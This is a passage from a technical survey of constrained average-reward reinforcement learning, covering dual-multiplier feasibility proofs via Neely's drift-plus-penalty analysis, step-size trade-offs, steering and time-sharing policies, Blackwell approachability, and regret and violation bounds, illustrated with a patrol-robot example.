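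The proof of tightness is also incomplete. It follows the multipliers only until they first return to a bounded set, which leaves out all later excursions. *Stochastic Routing and Scheduling Policies for Energy Harvesting Communication Networks* (2017) uses a similar argument, stopping the multipliers once the dual function is close to its minimum. Uslu and colleagues prove that on almost every run the dual function eventually comes about as close to its minimum as the step size allows. But this does not bound how far the multipliers can move away before they next return.

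Pemantle and Rosenthal (1998), in *Moment conditions for a sequence with negative drift to be uniformly bounded*, show that negative drift alone does not guarantee feasibility. In one of their examples, a process at time $n$ is either at 0 or at height $n$. From height $n$ it drops to 0 with probability $2/n$ and otherwise climbs by one, so its expected change is below $-1$. From 0 it jumps to height $n+1$ with probability $1/n$. These jumps never stop, and the process is at height $n$ with probability 1/3 at every time $n\ge2$. A multiplier that behaved like this would violate its requirement forever.

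The example depends on huge jumps. Pemantle and Rosenthal prove that the expected height stays bounded if the drift condition holds and the size of each change has a bounded moment of some order above two. The multipliers satisfy this moment condition because their vector moves by at most $\eta G$ per epoch.

*Saute RL* (2022) says it is unclear whether the algorithm "trains a policy satisfying the constraint almost surely". With the multipliers fixed, the trained policy generally does not satisfy the constraint almost surely, as the patrol robot example shows. The theorem applies to a run in which the updates never stop, and almost-sure satisfaction can be proved for that run.

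### Virtual queues close the gap

In *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, Neely (2010) studies controllers for communication networks that must keep averages such as power use within limits. For each limit the controller keeps a virtual queue, a running total that rises by any excess over the limit, falls by any unused amount, and never drops below zero. Dividing the dual update by $\eta$ gives the same rule, with queue length $Z_{i,k}=\lambda_{i,k}/\eta$.

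Neely's drift-plus-penalty algorithm chooses actions to keep the sum of a drift and a weighted penalty small. The drift is the expected growth of $\tfrac12\|Z\|^2$, and the penalty is whatever the controller wants to minimise on average. If the penalty is minus the reward and its weight is $1/\eta$, minimising Neely's bound on this sum is the same as maximising the Lagrangian. State augmentation is therefore drift-plus-penalty with an epoch in place of a time slot. One difference is that in Neely's network example, conditions are drawn afresh in every slot, whereas an agent in an MDP starts each epoch wherever the last one ended. The assumption of unbiased epochs removes this difference.

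With penalty $p_k=-\hat r_{0,k}$, Neely's condition is that in every epoch

$$\mathbb E\big[\tfrac12\|Z_{k+1}\|^2-\tfrac12\|Z_k\|^2\mid\mathcal H_k\big]+\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E[p_k\mid\mathcal H_k]\ \le\ a+\frac{p^*}{\eta}-\epsilon\sum_iZ_{i,k}$$

for some constants $a$, $p^*$ and $\epsilon>0$. His theorem also requires bounds on the moments of the penalty and the changes in queue length, which hold automatically when rewards are bounded. Then, with probability one, $Z_{i,k}/k$ tends to zero for every $i$, and the long-run average penalty is at most $p^*+a\eta$.

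Dividing the drift inequality for the multipliers by $2\eta^2$ gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\tfrac12\|Z_{k+1}\|^2-\tfrac12\|Z_k\|^2\mid\mathcal H_k\big]\ \le\ \frac{G^2}2+\frac R\eta-C\sum_iZ_{i,k},$$

which is Neely's condition without a penalty, with $\epsilon=C$. So $\lambda_{i,k}/k$ tends to zero with probability one, and the run is feasible.

Wei, Yu and Neely (2015), in *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm*, give a proof for bounded steps that shows why rare excursions die out. It has three steps, translated here into multipliers:

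1. If $\|\lambda_k\|$ is above $(2R+\eta G^2)/C$, its expected value falls by at least $\eta C/2$ in the next epoch. This follows from the drift of the squared length.
2. A process with such a drift and bounded steps rarely gets far above that level. There are constants $D$ and $\rho>0$, the same for all $k$, such that the probability of $\|\lambda_k\|>x$ is at most $De^{-\rho x}$.
3. For any $\delta>0$, the probability that $\|\lambda_k\|$ exceeds $\delta k$ is then at most $De^{-\rho\delta k}$. These probabilities have a finite sum over $k$, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma it happens only finitely often, with probability one.

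In the block example, an excursion in block $n$ had probability $1/n$, whereas here the probability of reaching a height proportional to $2^n$ is exponentially small in $2^n$.

Feasibility alone holds under even weaker assumptions. Another theorem in Neely's paper gives $Z_{i,k}/k\to0$ when the drift has only an upper bound, so a policy that meets the requirements with no margin is enough. The proof is short when steps are bounded. Setting $C=0$ in the drift inequality shows that the expected value of $\|\lambda_k\|^2$ is at most $k(\eta^2G^2+2\eta R)$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $\|\lambda_k\|$ exceeds $\delta k$ at epoch $k=n^2$ is at most a constant divided by $n^2$, and these probabilities have a finite sum. Between epochs $n^2$ and $(n+1)^2$, the multipliers have too few steps to grow much relative to $n^2$.

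But without a margin, this argument only shows that multipliers are typically of order $\sqrt k$ or less, so the bound on the average shortfall after $K$ epochs shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Strict feasibility keeps the multipliers from growing and improves the rate to $1/K$.

### Near-optimal in expectation or on every run?

The reward guarantee in expectation comes from adding up the same squared lengths. Start from $\lambda_0=0$, take expectations of the first inequality for $\|\lambda_{k+1}\|^2$, and sum over $K$ epochs. Every intermediate length cancels, and the last one is at least zero, so

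$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}\,g_{i,k}\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\eta G^2}2.$$

The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below $P^*$, so the expected reward in each epoch is at least $P^*$ minus the expected weighted surplus. Averaging over the epochs gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big[\hat r_{0,k}\big]\ \ge\ P^*-\frac{\eta G^2}2.$$

This bound holds after any finite number of epochs. It can hold early on because the agent does not yet have to meet its requirements. For example, the patrol robot spends half its time at $R_0$ in its first epochs, more than any feasible policy could.

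A guarantee on expected reward allows some runs to earn little. The robot's best feasible value is 1/3, and no run that meets both requirements can earn more. At $\eta=0.5$ the guaranteed expected reward is about 0.194, which is consistent with 58% of runs earning 1/3 and the other 42% earning nothing.

Combining Neely's theorem with the Lagrangian inequality rules this out. For any weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least $(1-\theta)$ times its value at an optimal policy plus $\theta$ times its value at $\pi^\dagger$. (If no policy attains $P^*$, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) Therefore

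$$\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda_k)\ \ge\ (1-\theta)P^*+\theta V_0(\pi^\dagger)+\theta C\sum_i\lambda_{i,k}.$$

No policy has to achieve this mixture of values, since the right side is just a weighted average of two lower bounds. Substituting it into the drift shows that Neely's condition holds with

$$a=\frac{G^2}2,\qquad p^*=-\big[(1-\theta)P^*+\theta V_0(\pi^\dagger)\big],\qquad \epsilon=\theta C.$$

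So with probability one, the run's own long-run average reward is at least

$$(1-\theta)P^*+\theta V_0(\pi^\dagger)-\frac{\eta G^2}2.$$

This holds for $\theta=1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on, and therefore, with probability one, for all of them at once. Letting $\theta$ shrink to zero gives

$$\mathbb P\Big(\liminf_{T\to\infty}\bar r_{0,T}\ \ge\ P^*-\frac{\eta G^2}2\Big)=1.$$

Neely lets the margin vanish in the same way in his network example. For the patrol robot, the share of time at $R_0$ is now at least 0.194 on almost every run, not just on average over runs. Because rewards are bounded, this implies the statement about expected reward.

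The proof of Neely's theorem relies on a law of large numbers due to Kolmogorov. The law is applied to a quantity defined in each epoch as the change in $\tfrac12\|Z\|^2$, plus $1/\eta$ times the amount by which the reward falls short of the target $-p^*$, minus $a$. Given the past, this quantity has an expected value of at most zero. The drift keeps the queues short, which stops the variance of the quantity from growing too fast, so its long-run average is at most zero with probability one. The changes in $\tfrac12\|Z\|^2$ add up to the final value minus the initial one, so their long-run average can't be negative. The long-run average reward shortfall is therefore at most $\eta a$ with probability one.

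This derivation requires only that the dual function be an upper bound on $P^*$, which is always true. Neither half requires the duality gap to be zero, so the theorem doesn't depend on the strong duality result that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues borrowed from the discounted setting.

### How large is the gap?

The theorem states the gap as $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ bounds each $|r_i-c_i|$ separately, but the proof uses $B$ as a bound on the length of the whole vector $g_k$. With $m$ constraints the squared length can be as large as $mB^2$, so the guaranteed gap may have to be $m$ times larger. A designer with a hundred constraints might therefore need a step size a hundred times smaller than the published formula suggests. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their $B$ for the whole vector.

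The error is modest for the patrol robot. At $\eta=0.5$, the bound of 2/3 on the size of each coordinate would give a gap of 0.11, while the correct squared length of 5/9 gives 0.14. The general formula, with a factor of $m=2$, gives 0.22.

Even the corrected bound is loose in this example. At $\eta=0.5$ the robot's multipliers stay positive after the first few epochs, so the bound on the average shortfall becomes an equality apart from a vanishing term. The robot therefore spends exactly a third of its time in each place, and the true gap is zero. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the maximum of the Lagrangian with $P^*$, which is lower whenever the multipliers differ from their optimal values.

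### Choosing the step size

The table shows how the step size affects the patrol robot. The third column gives the bound $\lambda_{i,K}/(\eta K)$ for a multiplier of 1 after $K=1{,}000$ epochs. The last column shows how long the multipliers take to rise from 0 to about 1, the point at which the robot starts to park in a region.

| Step size $\eta$ | Bound on reward gap | Shortfall after 1,000 epochs | Epochs before the robot parks |
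|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | at most 0.002 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | at most 0.01 | about 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | at most 0.1 | about 1,200 |

At $\eta=0.01$ the robot has not parked once after 1,000 epochs. It has spent about a quarter of its time in each region instead of a third, so the actual shortfall is about 0.083, close to the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.002 would take 50,000 epochs.

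In general, keeping the reward gap to at most $\varepsilon$ requires a step size proportional to $\varepsilon$, and reducing the shortfall to at most $\varepsilon$ then takes a number of epochs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, states that the same rate is known for expected averages under a Slater condition.

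For a single run, Wei and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the reward gap and every shortfall are of order $\varepsilon$ after

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\max\Big\{\log^2\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac2\delta,\ \log^3\frac2\delta\Big\}$$

slots, when random conditions are independent from slot to slot. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 99% of runs, this is about 2.1 million slots, against 10,000 for the expected averages, ignoring constants in both cases. With a single constraint the time drops to $\tfrac1{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\tfrac1\delta$, or about 280,000 slots.

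They also simulated the trade-off with two servers that share three queues of data packets. In each slot, the controller chooses which two queues to serve. Two of the three choices use one unit of energy and the other uses two. The lowest average energy use that keeps all the queues stable is 1.1 units per slot, which the controller approached without knowing how often packets arrive. With a larger weight on energy (a smaller $\eta$), it got closer to 1.1 but took longer, and the queues grew.

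Shrinking the step size over time could close the gap, but the agent would then respond more and more slowly to changes in its environment. *Network Resource Allocation via Stochastic Subgradient Descent* (2017) gives this as the reason for using constant steps, which let an algorithm adapt without a restart.

### What if the epochs are biased?

The assumption least likely to hold is that epochs are unbiased, since finite epochs almost never are. In their appendix, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume instead that long enough epochs make the bias in both the $r_i$ and the weighted reward $r_\lambda$ as small as desired, and that the dual function rises steeply enough far from its minimum.

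The condition on the dual function is redundant. If a strictly feasible policy exists, the dual function is at least $V_0(\pi^\dagger)+C\sum_i\lambda_i$. It therefore rises at least linearly in every direction, which is steep enough to meet the condition whenever the bias is smaller than $C$.

The condition on the bias is too strong. The weighted reward $r_\lambda$ grows with the multipliers, so no fixed $\beta$ can bound its bias for all of them. Suppose the patrol robot is at $R_1$ when the multipliers are 0 for $R_1$ and some large $M$ for $R_2$. On its way to $R_2$ it spends one step at $R_1$ and one at $R_0$, and loses $2M-1$ in weighted reward. The bias over an epoch is $(2M-1)/T_0$, which exceeds $\beta$ for any fixed $T_0$ when $M$ is large enough.

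The drift argument needs only a limit on the bias of the separate averages. Suppose that, wherever an epoch starts, the expected average of each $r_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below its long-run value, and that of $r_0$ at most $\varepsilon_0$ below. The drift inequality then holds with $C-\varepsilon$ in place of $C$ and $R+\varepsilon_0$ in place of $R$. As long as the bias $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the margin $C$, the run is still feasible with probability one. The weight $\theta$ can no longer shrink all the way to zero, only to $\varepsilon/C$, so the reward gap on almost every run becomes at most

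$$\frac{\eta G^2}2+\varepsilon_0+\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\big(P^*-V_0(\pi^\dagger)\big).$$

For the patrol robot, $(P^*-V_0(\pi^\dagger))/C$ is 2. If the robot always goes straight to its new region, it loses at most two steps there per epoch. With 1,000-step epochs, this makes $\varepsilon=0.002$ and adds 0.004 to the gap. But longer epochs mean fewer updates in the same number of steps. At $\eta=0.5$, 1,000 epochs take a million steps instead of 10,000.

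With the ten-step epochs used in the experiment, the bias can be 0.2, which is more than the largest possible margin of 1/6, so this general condition fails. Feasibility can still be shown directly. When a multiplier is above 1, the robot heads for the region with the larger multiplier and spends at least eight of the ten steps there. The weighted surplus is then at least 0.23 times the larger multiplier, so large multipliers still shrink and the robot is feasible with ten-step epochs too.

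This check relies on the robot going straight to its region, which maximising a long-run average doesn't guarantee. If $R_1$ is the best place to park, a policy that leaves $R_2$ with probability 1/1,000 per step and then parks at $R_1$ also maximises the average exactly, because the delay doesn't affect the limit. Starting from $R_2$, the robot would almost certainly stay there for the whole ten-step epoch. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that long epochs remove the bias because every policy has a stationary distribution. But policies settle at different speeds, and one epoch length has to suit all of them.

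If the agent can get trapped, no epoch length guarantees feasibility. In the irreversible gamble, the safe room meets the cost limit with a margin, so strict feasibility holds, and all costs and rewards are bounded. With its multiplier at zero, the agent prefers the gamble, and on half of all runs it ends up in the room that costs 1 per step. It cannot leave, so the average cost of every later epoch exceeds the limit by 0.5 under any policy, and the multiplier rises by $\eta/2$ per epoch forever without effect.

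## How can a running average be steered without penalty weights?

A multiplier in state-augmented learning is a running record of the shortfall, and it influences the agent by changing the weighted reward. An agent can also choose its next policy directly from the running average. In the simplest version, the agent uses one comparison to choose between two policies.

### Switching between two policies

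Ma and Makowski (1999), in *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition*, define a steering policy as one that alternates between two stationary policies so that the running average cost tracks a target value. One policy has a long-run average cost above the target, and the other has a long-run average cost below it.

The ergodic house with the slippery floor, where each step in room B earns and costs 1 and the limit is 0.6, has two such policies. Always trying for B costs 0.9 per step on average, and always trying for A costs 0.1. Whenever the steered robot is in A, it compares its average cost so far with 0.6. If the average is above 0.6, it tries for A until its next visit to A, and otherwise it tries for B. A run might begin like this:

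| Steps so far | Steps in B | Average cost | What the robot tries for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | B |
| 10 | 9 | 0.900 | A |
| 15 | 9 | 0.600 | B |
| 25 | 18 | 0.720 | A |
| 32 | 19 | 0.594 | B |
| 42 | 28 | 0.667 | A |
| 47 | 28 | 0.596 | B |

Between steps 25 and 32 the robot slipped into B once, so it needed two extra steps to bring the average down. Swings in the average shrink as the run gets longer. A typical ten-step trip to B adds 3 more units of cost than the limit allows, which moves the average by 0.3 at the start of the run and by 0.0003 after 10,000 steps.

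Under the stationary policy that tries to stay in B with probability 3/8, the average cost also tends to 0.6, but the policy doesn't correct for past deviations. After 10,000 steps the average is typically off by about 0.003, a larger error than under steering. This policy also requires computing the 3/8. *Implementation Issues for Markov Decision Processes* examines this difficulty: a fixed random mixture of two policies can hit the target, but one has to solve for its bias. Steering only requires knowing which policy has an average cost above the limit and which has one below.

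Convergence requires that the agent keep returning to some state, here room A, under either policy, with a finite expected time between visits. These visits divide the run into cycles, and all cycles under the same policy have the same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average over each policy's cycles converges to that policy's long-run average, and the overshoot from any single cycle has less and less effect on the running average.

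The two rooms with an open door show what can happen otherwise. Staying in L costs and earns nothing, staying in R costs 1 and earns 1, and each move costs 1 and earns nothing. The limit on average cost is 0.5. The policies "go to L and stay" and "go to R and stay" have no state that both keep visiting. Suppose a robot in L compares its average cost with the limit after every step. It moves to R, is then over the limit, moves back, waits two steps in L until the average has fallen to 0.5, and starts again. Its average cost converges to the limit, but it never earns anything, when it could have earned an average of 0.5 per step.

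Even with the recurrence condition, steering controls only the average cost. Suppose one policy has an average cost and reward of 1, a second has 0 for both, and a third has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.9. Steering between the first two to meet a cost limit of 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.5, although the third policy meets the same limit with a higher reward. The right two policies to steer between both maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so a designer may still use penalty weights to find them, but steering doesn't use the weights. The report version, *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, lists Beutler and Ross's problems with one cost limit among the applications.

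*Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026) uses the method this way to keep average transmission cost within a limit. It computes two policies, each with a different multiplier, so that one transmits more than the limit allows and the other does not. After each cycle, it chooses between them based on the sampling rate so far. The multipliers need not be exact. In the slippery house, one could be any value below 1 and the other any value above 1.

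### Sharing time according to a plan

With several constraints, knowing whether each average is above or below its threshold is no longer enough to choose a policy. A designer who knows the MDP can instead calculate in advance how much time to give each policy. *Time-sharing policies for controlled Markov chains* (1993) proposes policies that alternate deterministically between several stationary policies, switching only when the chain reaches a predetermined state.

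The share of time $\beta_i$ for each policy $g_i$ comes from a linear program that maximises $\sum_i\beta_iV_0(g_i)$ subject to $\sum_i\beta_iV_k(g_i)\ge c_k$ for every requirement $k$. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, prove that mixing only deterministic policies can achieve the optimal value, provided that every stationary policy keeps visiting every state.

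Since the agent switches once per cycle, it has to convert shares of time into shares of cycles. If a cycle under $g_i$ lasts $\tau_i$ steps on average, the share of cycles is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\beta_i/\tau_i}{\sum_j\beta_j/\tau_j}.$$

In the slippery house, the robot should spend 5/8 of its time trying for B. Cycles spent trying for B last 10 steps on average and the others only 10/9, so the B cycles should make up 5/32 of all cycles, or about 16%. The steered run above reached nearly the same ratio, 3 cycles in 19, without this calculation. Trying for B in 5/8 of the cycles, rather than for 5/8 of the time, would raise the average cost to 0.85.

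Altman and Shwartz apply the method to a server that shares its time among $K$ queues, with limits on several average costs that depend on the queue lengths. They mix the $K!$ policies that each serve the queues in a fixed priority order. These policies all have the same average cycle length, so no conversion is necessary. But ten queues have 3.6 million priority orders, so the program quickly becomes too large to write out in full.

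### Why only the limiting frequencies matter

Altman and Shwartz also study action time sharing, a more flexible scheme. For each state $x$ that the agent keeps visiting, the designer specifies the fraction $\alpha_x(a)$ of visits on which the agent should take action $a$. The agent can achieve these fractions in any way. For example, it can choose action $a$ at random with probability $\alpha_x(a)$ at each visit, which is an ordinary stationary policy, or keep a counter in each state and take the actions in turn.

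With counters, for example, the patrol robot can replace its fair coin by alternating between the two permitted moves in each place.

The reason is a balance of arrivals. Let $f(x)$ be the share of steps spent in state $x$. The number of arrivals at a state $y$ differs from the number that the transition probabilities predict only by an accumulation of zero-mean surprises, which grows more slowly than the number of steps. So in the limit

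$$f(y)=\sum_x f(x)\sum_a\alpha_x(a)\,P(y\mid x,a)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

These are the equations for the long-run shares of the stationary policy with action probabilities $\alpha_x(a)$. If that policy has a single recurrent class, the equations have only one solution, so every scheme with the same limiting fractions has the same long-run averages.

Altman and Shwartz assume that every stationary policy has a single recurrent class. They constrain expected averages and allow infinitely many states. With finitely many states, the balance argument holds on almost every run, so time sharing also meets the sample-path constraint, unlike choosing one policy at random at the start of the run.

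### Filling in unknown transition probabilities

Only the limit of the running average matters, so the agent can start with the wrong fractions as long as they approach the right ones. This lets it learn the transition probabilities while acting. It estimates them by counting how often each action leads from one state to another, solves the linear program using these estimates, adopts the resulting fractions, and repeats the process as the counts grow.

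Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains*, give two explicit policies for problems with several constraints and unknown transition probabilities, and prove them optimal under mild structural and feasibility conditions. *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains: Criteria and policies* (1991) shows that an agent that starts without knowing the probabilities can reach the same optimal cost as one that knows them from the start.

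The estimates have to converge, but they may not if the agent always acts on its current estimates. If an action does badly on its first few trials, the linear program may give it a share of zero. The agent then stops trying the action and never discovers that the trials were unlucky.

Forced exploration is the standard remedy. If the agent tries a random action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it explores infinitely often, so its estimates converge for every state that it keeps visiting. Exploration takes up 1,000 of the first million steps, or 0.1%, and this share tends to zero. If the expected time to recover from each experiment is bounded, exploration therefore does not worsen the long-run average of reward or constraint violations. The total loss still grows forever, however, and these theorems do not bound it. In an MDP with traps, such as the irreversible gamble, a single experiment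 can break the limit permanently.

A margin helps here as well. If the constraints can only just be met, a small error in the estimates can make the estimated linear program infeasible, and the agent then has no plan to follow.

### Moving a vector of averages towards a set

Steering by the current average also works for several quantities at once and in adversarial environments. David Blackwell developed the underlying theory, approachability, for repeated games in 1956. In *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, Mannor and Shimkin (2004) turned it into learning algorithms for games with states, where an adversary's actions may affect both the rewards and the next state.

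The paper introduces the idea with a heater and a cooler. Suppose cooling brings a room to between 14 and 16 degrees and heating brings it to between 24 and 26, depending on the weather, and the average temperature must lie between 19 and 21. The agent cools when the average so far is above 21 and heats when it is below 19. The average ends up in range whatever the weather, even though the room's temperature is always at least three degrees outside it.

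Mannor and Shimkin offer a partial way to handle limits on instantaneous values. The designer adds a quantity that is 1 whenever the temperature is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise, and requires its average to approach zero. If the agent achieves this, the fraction of time spent outside the range approaches zero, though the temperature may still leave the range infinitely often.

In general, the designer specifies a target set $S$ of acceptable average vectors. A policy approaches $S$ if the distance from the running average to $S$ tends to zero with probability one against every strategy of the adversary. Let $x$ be the current average, $p$ the point of $S$ closest to $x$, and $u$ the unit vector that points from $x$ to $p$. The agent combines the quantities into a single reward, using the coordinates of $u$ as weights, and follows a policy that is good for that reward.

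For example, suppose a patrol robot has so far spent 50% of its time at $R_0$, 30% at $R_1$ and 20% at $R_2$, and the target set requires at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. Its averages for these two regions are $(0.30,\,0.20)$, the closest point of the set is $(0.333,\,0.333)$, and the direction between them is $u=(0.24,\,0.97)$. A step at $R_2$ is then worth four times as much as one at $R_1$, so the robot goes to $R_2$ and stays there. The direction changes as the average moves. Its weights are proportional to the current shortfalls, as are the multipliers in the dual update if they start at zero and never return to it, but here there is no term for the main reward.

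Blackwell's condition states when this works. For every $x$ outside $S$, the agent must have a policy whose long-run average vector $\varphi$ satisfies

$$(\varphi-p)\cdot u\ \ge\ 0$$

whatever the adversary does. In other words, the agent can always produce averages on the far side of the line (or hyperplane) that touches $S$ at $p$ and is perpendicular to $u$.

The proof resembles the drift argument for multipliers. Treat each cycle as a single step with reward vector $m$, let $d_n$ be the distance to $S$ after $n$ steps, and let $B$ bound the length of $m-p$. Then

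$$(n+1)^2d_{n+1}^2\ \le\ n^2d_n^2-2n\,d_n\,u\cdot(m-p)+B^2.$$

By Blackwell's condition, the middle term is at most zero in expectation, so the expected value of $d_n^2$ is at most $B^2/n$ and the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This argument does not require a strictly feasible policy.

For a convex target set, the condition is also necessary. If it fails, the adversary has a stationary policy that keeps the average a fixed distance away from the set forever.

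Each cycle runs from one visit to a reference state to the next. Mannor and Shimkin assume that a single bound on the expected squared return time to this state holds for all policies of both players. The patrol robot violates this assumption because, once parked at $R_2$, it never returns to $R_0$ or $R_1$. Long blocks of fixed length can replace its cycles, with a small error from the moves between regions.

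### How many learners does it take?

An agent that doesn't know the environment has to learn a good policy for each direction it uses, and there are infinitely many directions. Mannor and Shimkin prove that a finite grid of them is enough. If no quantity vector is longer than $M$, using the policy for a grid direction within $\varepsilon/2M$ of the exact one violates Blackwell's condition by at most $\varepsilon$. Their main algorithm keeps one learner per grid direction and, at each visit to the reference state, picks the learner whose direction is closest to the current one. Learners picked only finitely often don't affect the long-run average, and the others keep learning indefinitely, so the average approaches the set to within $\varepsilon$.

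The number of learners grows like $(4M/\varepsilon)^k$ for $k$ quantities. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 1,600 for two quantities and 2.56 million for four, ignoring constants. A second algorithm uses only one learner at a time. It fixes a direction, trains on it long enough to do nearly as well as possible, and then starts a new learner on the new direction. In its basic form, it discards what the previous learner learned. A third algorithm is closer to Ma and Makowski's steering. It chooses among a few ready-made policies and finds the most useful one for each direction with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward.

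These methods only steer the average to a target. To maximise reward as well, Mannor and Shimkin add the reward as another coordinate and look for the highest reward level at which the agent can still approach the target. For the patrol robot, the target would be a third of the time at each region and at least a share $\rho$ at $R_0$, with $\rho$ as large as possible. Each direction gives an upper bound on $\rho$. With equal weights on the three places, every policy earns 1 per step and the target requires $\rho+\tfrac23$, so $\rho$ can be at most 1/3. These equal weights correspond to the optimal multipliers $(1,1)$.

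The agent has to estimate such bounds for all its grid directions, so it keeps exploring with a small constant probability. With probability one, it eventually comes as close as the designer likes to the best reward it can guarantee and to meeting every threshold. Constant exploration leaves a permanent error that the designer can reduce but not eliminate, unlike forced exploration at increasingly rare steps.

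### A policy-gradient version for continuous states

In a continuous state space, such as the exact temperature and humidity of a room, an agent typically never returns to the same state. Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace the reference state with a set of states. A cycle ends when the agent is in this set and at least $L_{\min}$ steps have passed. They also replace the many learners with a single actor-critic, which improves one policy (the actor) using running estimates of how good each state is (the critic). The direction changes more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can adapt to it.

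Their theorem bounds the final distance to the target set, with probability one and against every adversary, by the long-run size of

$$\Delta+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+2R_{\max}\,\|u'-u\|+\frac{H}{L_{\min}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one for the direction $u'$ in use, and $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the error from policies that the chosen form cannot represent. The third term measures how far $u'$ lags behind the exact direction $u$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward vector. The last term comes from cycles that start and end at different points of the return set. Misra and colleagues don't prove that $\Delta$ tends to zero, and a policy-gradient method can get stuck at a poor policy, so the bound identifies the sources of error but doesn't guarantee that the errors will be small.

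The simulated task was to control the climate of a 50-square-metre room for 180 days, with targets for comfort, humidity and energy cost, while an adversary shifted the outdoor temperature and chose the occupancy. Over 12 runs, the new method, with its single learner, ended at an average distance of 0.064 from the target set, compared with 0.209 for Mannor and Shimkin's method with 15 learners and 0.116 for fixed equal weights. Each of the 15 learners had only about 12 days of practice on average, so the result is little evidence of which method is better in the long run. The lead over fixed weights is about twice its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, which is only suggestive. On average the new method still slightly missed two of its three targets, with a cost of €0.207 per hour instead of €0.20 and a comfort violation of 0.524 degrees instead of 0.5.

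### Which method suits which problem?

| | Needed in advance | Constraints | Reward | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | two policies, one on each side of the target, and a state both keep visiting | one | depends on the pair | average cost converges to the target on the run |
| Time sharing | the transition probabilities, or time to estimate them | several | optimal | constraints on expected averages, and on almost every run if there are finitely many states |
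| Approachability | a target set, a bound on the rewards and a reference state | several, with a cost that can grow exponentially | only with the extra search for the best target | within $\varepsilon$ of the set with probability one, against any adversary |

Few methods do better than steering when there is a single limit and two policies that are already good, since steering works even if the transition probabilities are unknown. Time sharing makes more sense when several limits interact and the environment follows fixed probabilities. If the probabilities change, its planned shares may break a limit until the agent has relearned the probabilities. Approachability also handles changing probabilities, but an agent that prepares for the worst adversary may earn less reward than a fixed environment would have allowed.

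## What does learning an unknown environment cost in reward and violations?

Altman and Shwartz's adaptive policies eventually earn the optimal long-run average without knowing the transition probabilities in advance, but their theorems put no limit on what the agent loses on the way. A long-run average cannot show that loss, so learning theory counts totals instead. Suppose there is a single requirement that $r_1$ average at least $c_1$, and let $P^*$ be the best feasible value. After $T$ steps, the regret and the cumulative violation are

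$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(P^*-r_0(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(c_1-r_1(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The lost reward and the violation are both totals over the actual run, so they are random. Surpluses offset shortfalls in the violation total, whereas Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, count only the shortfalls.

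Regret can be negative. In its first epochs, the state-augmented patrol robot spends half its time at $R_0$, while the best feasible policy spends a third of its time there. The robot's regret therefore falls by 1/6 per step, and its violation rises by 1/12 per step in each of the two regions. Because every step is either at $R_0$ or in one of the regions, this robot's regret on any run equals minus the sum of its two violations.

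Yu, Baek and Lee prove a general version for weakly communicating MDPs with one requirement. With high probability,

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ -\lambda^*\,\text{Violation}(T)-O(\sqrt T),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. An agent can get ahead of the best feasible policy by more than order $\sqrt T$ only by falling behind on the requirement, and $\lambda^*$ is the exchange rate. A low regret therefore means little unless the violation is low too.

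If both totals grow more slowly than $T$, the average losses per step shrink to zero. The exponent determines how quickly, as this table shows with constants and logarithms left out:

| Growth of the total | Average after a million steps | Steps until the average is 0.001 | The same at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt T$ | 0.001 | a million | 12 days |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 | a billion | 32 years |
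| $T^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | a trillion | 32,000 years |

Yu, Bae and Lee note that $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for an algorithm that controls both totals.

### When every policy explores

Learning is easiest in an ergodic MDP, where the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. For this case, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret over $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt T$ and whose violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on $T$. With an earlier algorithm by Singh, Gupta and Shroff, both regret and violation grow like $T^{2/3}$.

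The agent follows one policy for an episode long enough to visit every state. From this data it estimates how good each action is for a weighted mix of reward and cost, makes the better actions slightly more likely, and updates the weight. It also aims below the cost limit by a slack that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Over $T$ steps the slack adds up to order $\sqrt T$, which is enough to cancel the violations made while learning and lowers total reward by only order $\sqrt T$.

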